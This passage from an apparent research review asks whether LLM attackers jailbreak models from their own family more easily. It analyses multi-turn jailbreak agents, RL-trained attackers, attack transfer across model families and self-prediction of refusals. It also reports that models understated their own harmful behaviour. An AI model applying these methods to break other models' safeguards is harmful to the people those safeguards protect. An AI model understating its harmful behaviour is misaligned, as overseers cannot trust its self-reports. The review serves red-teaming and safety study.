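A study of this size could detect a fairly small self-attack effect. If 20 of the attackers also faced the original models they came from, with 50 requests per pair, success rates around 77% and pair-specific variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, as assumed before, the standard error of the effect would be about 0.10 logits. An effect of 0.2 logits, enough to raise a success rate from 77% to about 81%, would be barely detectable. The weakest targets would add little information because their success rates are close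 to 100%. The analysis would need no new attacks, only the success rate for each pair, which the study shows in a heatmap.

### Related pairs among reasoning models

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used ordinary commercial and open models with their refusal training in place. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, attacked nine targets. Each attacker received one harmful request and general instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further guidance. The target could see the earlier turns but not the attacker's instructions or reasoning.

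The list had 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories. Three judge models rated every answer for harm from 0 to 5, and an attack counted as a success only at the maximum score. Nearly all of the successes were due to the attackers' conversations. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, with no attacker, even the weakest target reached the maximum score on only 4.3% of them.

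In four of the 36 pairs, the attacker and target are related. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked a copy of itself. DeepSeek-R1 attacked DeepSeek-V3, which shares the base model R1 was built from. Grok 3 Mini attacked Grok 3, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacked the 30-billion-parameter version. The table gives each attacker's overall success rate against all nine targets, and the overall success rate of all four attackers against each of these four targets.

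| Related pair | Attacker's overall rate | Target's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini on Grok 3 | 87.1% | at most 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on itself | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B on Qwen3 30B | 12.9% | 71.4% |

These overall rates can't be the row and column averages of a complete grid, because in such a grid the average of the attackers' averages equals the average of the targets' averages. The four attackers' rates average 65.4%. Seven of the nine targets have stated rates, from 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. For all nine to average 65.4%, the other two would have to average 112%.

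All the rates are multiples of one seventieth, so each probably counts a request as broken if any of the possible partners succeeded. The study's headline rate of 97.1% counts requests this way, with 68 of the 70 drawing a maximum harm score in at least one pair. The attackers' rates are higher overall because an attacker with nine targets has nine chances at each request, while a target faces only four attackers.

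Rates of this kind set an upper limit on a related pair's success, because a pair cannot have more successful requests than its attacker or its target had overall. For Qwen, they also show that at least one unrelated attacker did better against the smaller Qwen3 model than the large Qwen3 model did. The large model succeeded on at most nine requests against any target, while the smaller one was jailbroken on 50. The three unrelated attackers must therefore account for at least 41 of those 50, so at least one of them succeeded on 14 or more.

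The large Qwen3 model did badly against every target, so this is not evidence of a family penalty. Hagendorff and colleagues found that it often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It drew 2,003 refusals in about 6,300 turns, compared with 801 for Gemini. Because the attacker is the larger of the two models, a formula based only on the capability gap would predict a high success rate, and the shortfall would look like a very large penalty for attacking a model from the same family. Unlocked attackers' success rates follow their exam scores fairly closely, but those of an attacker used as released may not, so its general strength has to be estimated from its results against models from other families.

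DeepSeek carries the opposite risk. R1 had the highest overall success rate of the attackers, and V3 was jailbroken at the highest overall rate of the targets, so their pair should have a high success rate even if being in the same family has no effect. Suppose the average pair succeeded on 40% of requests, R1 averaged 65% across its targets and V3 averaged 70% across its attackers. The additive model would predict 87% for R1 against V3. An observed rate of 80% would be well above both averages but below the prediction, which would point to a family penalty.

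R1 often recognised that a jailbreak had worked, cited ethical concerns and stopped. Gemini tended to thank the target and ask for nothing more. Hagendorff and colleagues note that stopping early usually kept the harm score below the maximum. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing and had the highest average harm score per turn (2.19, compared with 1.85 for R1). Stopping at the first sign of success lowers an attacker's scores most against the target that complies most easily. For R1 that target is V3, its own relative, so stopping early could produce a family penalty unrelated to shared training.

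The Grok pair has a different problem. Grok 3 wrote the 70 requests, was one of the nine targets and served as one of the three judges. It also had the highest average harm score when it received the requests directly. This may only reflect weak safety training, but a list from another source would better test whether Grok 3 Mini has an advantage against Grok 3.

Even success rates for all 36 pairs would give only a rough estimate of a common family effect, g. Each attacker has exactly one relative among the targets, and the other five targets have none among the attackers. In the additive model, those five add nothing to the estimate of g, although they help show whether one family differs from another. The estimate is therefore only as precise as one from a four-by-four grid. With 70 requests per pair and the same assumption about quirks, its standard error is at least 0.22 logits, so being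 in the same family would have to raise a 50% success rate to about 61% before the effect could be distinguished from chance.

### Recent comparisons with Qwen attackers

Several 2026 studies, including one by Rahman and colleagues, tested attackers from one model family, usually Qwen, against targets from both the same family and others. Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, also used Qwen3 models to write their attacks, each of which combined a harmful request with harmless tasks. They compared their main attacker, which has 32 billion parameters, with a 14-billion-parameter version given the same combinations of tasks. The targets were four smaller Qwen3 models, a Mistral model and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, one of them without instruction training.

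A second Qwen attacker does not help to isolate kinship. Let Q be a Qwen target and M the Mistral target, and leave out chance and the quirks of individual pairs. For either attacker, the difference in logits between the two targets is

$$L_{iQ}-L_{iM}=b_Q-b_M+g$$

The attacker's strength cancels, so both attackers give the same equation. It contains the sum of the difference in target weakness and the family effect, and adding more Qwen attackers cannot separate the two.

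The results of Panfilov and colleagues suggest which way this would mislead. An equally capable attacker succeeded on 79% to 95% of requests against Qwen2.5 targets and on 62% to 86% against Mistral targets. The midpoints of those ranges are about one logit apart. If Qwen3 and the newer Mistral models differ in the same way, a study with only Qwen attackers would show much higher success against Qwen targets than against others, but attackers from any other company might have the same advantage against Qwen targets. Qwen-on-Qwen pairs are common because Qwen models are open and rarely refuse to attack, so pooling same-family results across studies will include many pairs with weak targets.

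Tian and Tandon's design would be easy to extend. Their procedure checks whether each query conceals the harmful request while still containing it before any target sees the query, so the queries are not fitted to a particular target, unlike the finished IRIS prompts. Adding a large Gemma model as a second attacker, with the same tasks and number of candidate queries, would give a two-by-two comparison in which each attacker faces targets from its own family and from the other. Two families would still be too few to measure the family effect precisely, but the comparison would separate that effect from the weakness of Qwen targets.

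The large red-team study of Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, has no same-family pairs, because both of its attackers were Qwen models. Its figures therefore measure how well Claude models withstand attackers from another family. They are very precise, since with 7,826 requests a success rate of 5% has a standard error of only about 0.05 logits.

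Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same Qwen attacker on the same requests. A one-shot attack without feedback had a success rate of 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, a difference of two logits. A tree search that revised its prompts had success rates of 8.52% and 5.02%, a difference of less than 0.6 logits. Much of that smaller difference came from how often the models replied. Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of the search's attempts and Fable 5 to 56%, and among the prompts that drew a reply, the search succeeded about equally often (10.1% and 9.7%). A target's weakness, b<sub>j</sub>, therefore depends on the attack method.

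Anthropic could supply the missing pairs by running a helpful-only Claude attacker on the same requests with the same two methods. It would also have to run both the Claude and Qwen attackers against some non-Claude targets, as any such test requires.

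## Whether related models break on the same prompts

The argument that an attacker model does better against models from its own family depends on related models failing on the same prompts. Researchers can test whether they do without an attacker by sending a fixed list of prompts to models whose relationship they know. Commercial models are poorly suited to this test because developers rarely disclose what two versions have in common. Chang and colleagues instead built a population of small models with a known family tree.

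### A family tree of 150 models

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection made for comparing pretraining data. A "data recipe" is a source of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. Chang and colleagues took 25 recipes and, for each one, three base models of a billion parameters whose pretraining runs differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, as described earlier, to get 150 models.

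Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million answers in total. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's score on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals, so each model has a profile of 3,212 scores. The correlation between two profiles measures whether the same prompts break both models. It does not depend on how often they break, so two models could correlate perfectly even if one broke twice as often as the other.

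Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each score, so even two identical models would not correlate at exactly 1. To remove this noise, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the two resulting profiles. If h is that correlation, the reliability of the full profile is

$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

$$r_{\mathrm{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

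For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, each profile has a reliability of 0.947, and a raw correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.845.

### The pretraining run matters more than the data

The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. The third column covers prompts that the first model answered at least 90% of the time, and shows the share that the second model also answered that often. The last column compares attack templates, which are reusable text placed around a request to jailbreak a model. It shows how often the order of two templates reversed on the second model when one had beaten the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

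| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over | Reversed template rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The same template, out of 91, was best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

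Even sharing a random seed does little to make two models break on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. The graphics processors had done the arithmetic in slightly different orders, which pushed the weights apart from the first training step. By the end of training, one rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed. Two models therefore break on the same prompts because they descend from one particular set of trained weights.

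Models from separate runs still agree a good deal, mainly because some templates work well against every model and some requests easily get through. Chang and colleagues estimated these general effects on 1,212 prompts that combined 300 requests with the 91 templates, then subtracted them. Before the subtraction, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.210 higher than the correlation between models from separate runs on the same data. Afterward, it was 0.525 higher. A study that doesn't make this correction will understate what closely related models have in common.

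An attacker, though, loses little by reusing the best prompts from one model on another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts broke a model from the same training run 99.4% as often as they broke the first model. The figure was 93.1% for a model from a separate run on the same data and 91.9% for one trained on different data. The strongest prompts in this experiment worked so widely that a closer relationship between the models could add little to their success.

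### How often a model breaks

Training data has more influence on how often a model breaks. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in the models' average scores, the pretraining run within a recipe 32%, and the post-training order 19%. In the additive equation, a model's average vulnerability is part of target weakness, b<sub>j</sub>, not the family effect. Two models trained on the same data may therefore both be easy to jailbreak, even if neither is easier for the other to jailbreak than for an unrelated model.

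A single model also gives limited evidence about the effect of its training data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the recipes' six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A developer who retrains a model on unchanged data should therefore expect the safety score to change and different prompts to cause the failures.

### What the experiment leaves open

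The result also held at 150 and 300 million parameters for one recipe, and it held when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with another public set. Whether it holds for models hundreds of times larger is unknown. Testing this would be expensive because the design needs several complete pretraining runs of the same model.

All 150 models also had the same architecture and post-training method. The pairs with different data are therefore much more alike than a Claude model and a Gemini model, so 0.779 is probably too high for a real cross-family pair. The experiment also cannot show how much similar safety training adds to the similarity between commercial models from the same family, because it did not compare models with different safety training.

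The judge, WildGuard, was also unreliable. It missed many refusals, so it put the average score at 0.528, while an audit suggested a true value of about 0.278. Models from one run often give nearly identical answers, so a repeated mistake by the judge could make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs. With the judge's labels on the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The judge's mistakes may therefore have exaggerated the difference, but they don't fully explain it.

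### Attacks trained on one model and tried on its relatives

A fixed list of prompts leaves out the search for new attacks. Researchers also run transfer experiments, in which they develop an attack on one model and then try it on others. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as an attacker. Their method, TRACE, estimates how much each message in a conversation contributed to the result and rewards the attacker accordingly. The attacker trains against a fixed target and can send up to five messages per attempt. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with one attempt per request, averaged over three runs.

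| Trained against | Success there | Success on relatives | Success on unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.84% | Qwen2.5-14B 70.65%, 32B 67.30%, 72B 64.15% | gpt-oss-20b 43.19%, Llama 3.1 8B 45.28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.07% | gpt-oss-120b 75.47%, GPT-4.1 mini 76.10%, GPT-4o 71.06% | Qwen2.5-7B 85.32%, Llama 3.1 8B 55.97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.51% | Gemma 3 4B 80.50%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.76%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.23% | not reported |

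The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight line, and Gemma is Google's. In the Qwen row, even the least vulnerable related model broke about 19 percentage points more often than either unrelated model. He and colleagues suggest that models in a family have partly similar safety patterns. The gpt-oss row supports this idea less, because the attacker did better against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B than against any related OpenAI model.

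The likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B is weak against attackers in general. Before any training, the same attacker broke it on 45% of requests, compared with 23% for both Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a difference of about one logit. After training, the attacker did better on Qwen2.5-72B than on the two unrelated models by only 0.8 logits, so a general weakness in Qwen models could account for the whole difference. He and colleagues do not report how the untrained attacker or an attacker trained on Llama did against the larger Qwen models. The Llama-trained attacker would be the better test, since it broke Qwen2.5-7B on 89.3% of requests, slightly more than the attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B itself.

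A partial comparison of this kind exists for Google's models. An attacker trained against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B, neither of them Google models, succeeded on 79.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.8% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, beating the Gemma-trained attacker by 11 and 8 percentage points. Training on a related model was therefore not the best preparation, but these figures do not rule out a benefit from it, because training against two targets probably made the other attacker stronger overall. A fairer comparison would also test an attacker trained on gpt-oss alone against Gemini, and the Gemma-trained attacker against OpenAI's models.

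The attacker jailbroke Gemma 3 4B about four percentage points more often than Gemma 3 27B, the model it had trained on. The standard error of this difference is up to about five points, and the difference reversed when the attacker had three attempts per request (91.8% on the 4B model and 92.5% on the 27B model). The smaller model may also be easier to jailbreak in general.

Transfer also depended heavily on whether training used TRACE's optional penalty for each refusal the attacker draws. The penalty raised success on the training target and lowered it on other targets.

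| Trained against → tested on | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemini 2.5 Flash (related) | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemini 2.5 Pro (related) | 70.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → gpt-oss-20b (unrelated) | 66.2% | 41.4% |

The penalty made the attacker fit its training target more closely, and the Gemini results fell even though Gemini is related to that target. Within each column, related and unrelated pairs have similar rates. In the earlier table, the Gemma attacker trained without the penalty and the Qwen attacker trained with it. Most of the difference between the Gemini rates of about 70% and the Qwen attacker's 43% on gpt-oss-20b therefore comes from the penalty, although it could look like strong evidence that related models break on the same prompts.

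Every attacker in these experiments was a Qwen model, so the rates on Qwen targets reflect both the attacker's relation to the target and the target's relation to the model the attacker was trained against.

### One source model and 36 open targets

*JailBound* tests a wider range of targets. It uses the weights of Qwen2.5-14B to search automatically for attacks, converts the results to text, and sends them to 45 other models. Nine of these are closed commercial models, which may have extra filters, so the fairest comparison is among the 36 open ones. Averaged over the two search methods, the attacks succeeded on 47.6% of requests to the ten Qwen models and 46.1% of requests to the 26 other open models.

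The Qwen models were, however, harder to break at the start. Before the search improved them, the same prompts succeeded on an average of 15.9% of requests to the Qwen models and 24.4% of requests to the others. A straight line fitted to the 26 unrelated models, predicting transfer from this starting rate, gives about 40% for the Qwen models. Their actual rate is seven percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 4.5, which is weak evidence that attacks transfer better to related models. Adjusting for the starting rate is an imperfect correction because the starting prompts came from a generator built from Qwen2.5-14B, so that rate may already include part of any family effect.

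Transferred attacks succeeded on an average of 44.3% of requests to the five other models in the source model's own generation, Qwen2.5, and 50.9% of requests to the five newer Qwen3.5 models. The Qwen3.5 models were also further above the line. If being related to the source model were responsible, the Qwen2.5 models should have been more vulnerable than the Qwen3.5 models.

Results from a single pair of related models can be very misleading. Attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 56.5% of requests to Qwen2.5-32B, while attacks developed on Qwen2.5-32B itself succeeded on only 20.1%. This gap need not come from the models' shared family, because OpenChat-3.6, from another developer, had the same pattern, with rates of 67.7% and 24.6%. The search for attacks evidently works much better on some models than on others, whatever their family. *JailBound* draws no causal conclusion about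 family similarity.

Attacks fitted more closely to the source model again transferred less well. One search method looks for the strongest attack on the source model, and the other looks for attacks near the point where the model's behaviour changes. The first did better on the source, Qwen2.5-14B (71.6% against 48.4%), but the second did better on all 45 other models, including the other Qwen models.

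### Whether relatives fail on the same requests

Two models can also be vulnerable on the same requests but need different prompts to break them. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied an adversary who takes each harmful request to several models and succeeds if any of them answers it. They optimised a separate attack for each model, so their results concern whether models fail on the same requests, not whether an attack that breaks one model also breaks another.

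If the models' failures were independent, the chance of breaking at least one of them would be

$$1-\prod_{m}(1-p_m)$$

where p<sub>m</sub> is the success rate on model m. If the failures overlapped completely, attacking the whole group would achieve no more than attacking its weakest member. The measured rate lies between these two values, and a rate close to the weakest member's indicates a large overlap. The table applies this to groups of four models on AdvBench requests. Its first two attacks, GCG and ReMiss, add optimised text to a request, and the third, MLAI, uses images.

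| Group and attack | Weakest model | Any of the four | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different families, GCG | 46.2% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama family, GCG | 28.8% | 39.3% | 56.6% |
| Different families, ReMiss | 86.5% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama family, ReMiss | 39.8% | 50.2% | 73.6% |
| Different families, MLAI | 72.1% | 88.5% | 97.1% |
| LLaVA family, MLAI | 74.0% | 84.8% | 93.6% |

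For the Llama models, the measured rate is about a third of the way from the weakest model's rate to the rate expected if the models failed independently. For the mixed groups of text models, it is half to four-fifths of the way. The Llama models therefore fail on the same requests more than models from different families do. The difference is smaller for LLaVA, a line of models that accept images (55% of the way, compared with 66% for the mixed group). Xiang and colleagues compared six pairs of groups in this way, and the related group overlapped more in five. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups also differ in overall vulnerability, which affects this measure.

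The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6, a more closely related pair, broke on 33.7% and 14.4% of requests respectively, and at least one of them broke on 37.7%. Both therefore broke on 10.4%, so 72% of the requests that broke the larger model also broke the smaller one. The odds of breaking one model were about seven times as high for requests that broke the other as for requests that didn't. The same calculation for six pairs of image models from different families gives ratios between about 2 and 9, because any two models tend to fail on the easier requests. The LLaVA ratio is towards the top of that range but within it, so it is not strong evidence of a family resemblance.

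Xiang and colleagues also ran a test that could have isolated the effect of kinship. They trained attack generators on four open models and used them on four closed ones, pairing each closed model with a plausible relative: Qwen2-VL with Qwen-VL-Max, GLM-4V-9B with GLM-4V-Plus, Gemma 3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and MiniGPT-4 with GPT-4o. They then compared these pairings with random pairings of the same models. Each complete pairing includes every generator and every target exactly once, so when the results are averaged in logits, the generators' strengths and the targets' weaknesses cancel between two pairings, and only effects specific to particular pairs remain.

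Xiang and colleagues report that the related pairings did better than the random ones, but they give no figures for the random pairings, so readers cannot tell how large the advantage was. With only four models on each side, one unusually good match could have produced it.

### Distillation and similar internal representations

MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4o come from different developers, but MiniGPT-4's language model, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for attack strings on Vicuna and similar open models, then tried the strings on commercial models. Their strongest combination succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2% to Claude 2. They suggested that the attacks worked especially well on OpenAI's models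 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output.

The rates only partly fit an explanation based on distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable, as expected, but PaLM 2 broke more often than GPT-4, even though Vicuna's developers had not trained it on PaLM's answers. Claude 2's low rate may only mean that it was harder to break. Because all the source models had similar origins, the experiment could not distinguish a special connection with ChatGPT from a general weakness in GPT-3.5.

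Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) later tested the mechanism more directly in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, comparing 33 attacks across 20 open models. Attacks transferred more often when they were strong on the source model, and when the source and target models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts, meaning the patterns of activity those prompts produce inside the network. The researchers then trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts only. This made the two models' representations more similar, and attacks transferred between them more often.

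That intervention is stronger evidence than any comparison of existing families, because it changes the target's similarity to the source without switching to a different target. It also shows that attacks can transfer better after distillation even when the training data contains no jailbreaks or refusals. A study could therefore replace the yes-or-no family term, s<sub>ij</sub>, with a measured similarity between the two models, but this requires access to both models' internal activity.

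### From shared weak points to an attacker's advantage

All these experiments compare targets with each other, but the family effect concerns an attacker and a target. Shared weak points help a related attacker only if the attacker tends to write prompts that would work on itself.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this tendency. Let D be the number of percentage points by which an attacker's prompts do better on its own copy than a typical prompt does. If models' scores vary by similar amounts and are linearly related, the same prompts should do about rD points better than typical on a target whose profile correlates with the attacker's at r. The advantage over an unrelated target of equal weakness is then

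$$(r_{\mathrm{related}}-r_{\mathrm{unrelated}})\,D$$

Suppose D is 20 points, a substantial bias towards the attacker's own weaknesses. The correlations that Chang and colleagues measured give the following.

| Target's relation to the attacker | Correlation | Gain over a typical prompt | Advantage over an unrelated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 20.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |
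| Same data, separate run | 0.811 | 16.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Different data | 0.779 | 15.6 points | none |

Most of the gain would carry over to any target. An exact copy has an advantage of about 0.18 logits at a 50% success rate, close to the smallest effect that a study the size of Panfilov and colleagues' could detect. The advantage for a sibling from a separate pretraining run would be too small to detect. Unrelated models are probably less alike in practice than models that differ only in their data, which would make the advantage larger. If unrelated models correlated at 0.5, an exact copy would have an advantage of 10 points and a sibling from a separate run about 6.

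Any such advantage should shrink as attackers learn from the target's answers. TRACE attackers learned from thousands of conversations with the target, not from knowledge of themselves. Their success on a target's siblings is evidence that an attack can transfer between related targets, but it is not yet a family effect in the sense of g.

If D is zero, the advantage is zero, however similar the models are. An attacker could raise D by first testing its prompts on a copy of itself, which requires only access to the model. In an ordinary test, the attacker writes its first message without doing this, so D depends on whether a model can identify its own weak points.

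## Whether a model knows what would break it

A model might use predictions of its own refusals to find prompts that jailbreak it, as Wu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues assumed. This would produce a family effect only if the model could predict its own refusals better than an equally able model could from the same evidence about the first model.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge that people have of their own mental states and outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behaviour. The paper also describes a language model that only appeared to have such access. Researchers asked the model to report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Its reports followed the style of the text it had just written, and a different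 model that read the same text inferred the temperature just as well.

Refusals pose the same problem, because any capable model can predict that a chatbot will decline an obviously harmful request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings each, and then sent the request to a fresh session of the same model. The last column of the table covers requests that a model refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time.

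| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct predictions near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 78–79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66–69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 56–67% |

The study had no outside predictor, but how well one might do can be estimated from its figures. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, with 200 of the 300 in the lowest three. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level three and 57% at level four. If models also answered everything below level three and refused everything at level five, a person who knew only the levels could be right 93% of the time by predicting refusal only for levels four and five. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly beat that. Most of the models' accuracy therefore need not reflect any special knowledge of themselves.

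An attacker mainly needs to predict what happens near the boundary between refusing and complying, where the models' predictions were worst. The requests were also plain, and predicting that a model will refuse a plain request is easier than predicting which rewording would change its answer.

### Self-prediction against prediction by another model

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison that Gondil's study lacks, though not on refusals. Models were asked to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether the answer would favour a short-term option. They had to reply without first writing out their reasoning.

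Before fine-tuning, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on sets of questions that neither had seen in training. The rows below show the models making the predictions, and the columns show the models whose behaviour they predicted.

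| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The double difference used earlier for attackers and targets gives

$$(-0.060+0.549)-(-0.763+0.024)=1.228=2g$$

The advantage of self-prediction, g, is about 0.61 logits, enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 65%. More training data did not eliminate this advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

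In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage did not extend to every task. Models predicted properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, no better than if they had guessed the most common result. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint or objection would sway them. On that task, Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to jailbreaking, since both involve predicting how the pressure in a message will change an answer.

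Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by running part of the computation that would produce it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that such self-simulation counts as privileged access but need not involve the model representing its own mental processes. An attacker would benefit either way, but self-simulation seems to work only for short answers. It might still be enough to predict a refusal that is evident from the first few words.

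### Privileged access or similarity

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and that alone could make it the best predictor of its own behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability and also asked the model which was better. A second experiment did the same for pairs of words that could continue a text.

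If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in random seed. More similar models predicted each other better, but being the same model added no further benefit. In the grammar experiment, after adjusting for similarity, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities was about 0.05 lower for a model paired with itself than for two models from the same family or from different families.

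The result is not decisive, because the correlation was at most 0.25 even within a single model. Song and colleagues also did not fine-tune their models, while Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage only after fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, interprets the two studies together as showing that models predict themselves better than others can. It attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and does not take it as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing.

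The two explanations, similarity and privileged access, predict different results in jailbreak tests. If similarity is the explanation, models post-trained from the same pretraining run should predict each other's refusals almost as well as their own, because nearly the same prompts break them. Privileged access should let an exact copy of a model predict its refusals better than these related models can.

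Jailbreaks should also be a better test of self-knowledge than grammar. Song and colleagues found no significant difference in grammatical preferences between models that differed only in seed, which left little room for one such model to predict its own preferences better than the other could. Models from separate runs often break on different jailbreak prompts, which leaves more room for such an advantage. A researcher could train one model on records of its own refusals, train a sibling and an unrelated model on the same records, and have all three predict the first model's responses to new jailbreak prompts.

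### Tests from 2026

More recent results conflict, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the Binder design with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also compared Llama and Qwen models and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. A model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

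*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite. It measured how much an explanation of one model's answer helped a second model predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. However, none of the other models came from the same family as the first, so an explanation from one that did might have helped just as much.

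Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for privileged access in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its response would change if one part of the prompt were removed. In one task, which tested refusals, that part described the user's role. The training answers described the original model's behaviour, but training also changed that behaviour slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63% of the time.

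Guo, Ruis and colleagues also ran a control on multiple-choice questions. They trained a second copy of the original Qwen model on the first trained model's behaviour and explanations. The second copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, less often than the first model explained itself. The two models were extremely similar and the second had direct evidence about the first, so similarity is unlikely to explain the gap. An ordinary attacker has had no such training, however, and without it the same Qwen model gave correct explanations only 14% to 18% of the time. The researchers also warn that the method stops working when a model refuses nearly everything, because its behaviour then provides almost no variation to learn from.

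Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied models without special training, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as misusing tools, lying under pressure and giving in to a user's objections. Each of 12 models received the exact test items and predicted how often it would behave in a given way under different conditions. They then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

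| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

The last figure makes the other models look somewhat better than they are, because averaging several answers removes noise. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Similarity between the models does not fully explain this small gap, because in some of the evaluations most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model.

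Models also understated their harmful behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave them only a general description of the situation, the models predicted harmful behaviour 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. An attacker with the same bias might overlook attacks that would work on a copy of itself.

### From prediction to attack

A small advantage in prediction produces a small advantage in attack. Suppose an attacker drafts ten prompts and sends the one it predicts will do best. If the prompts' success rates are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the predictions correlate with them at r, the expected gain over an average prompt is

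$$1.54\,r\,s$$

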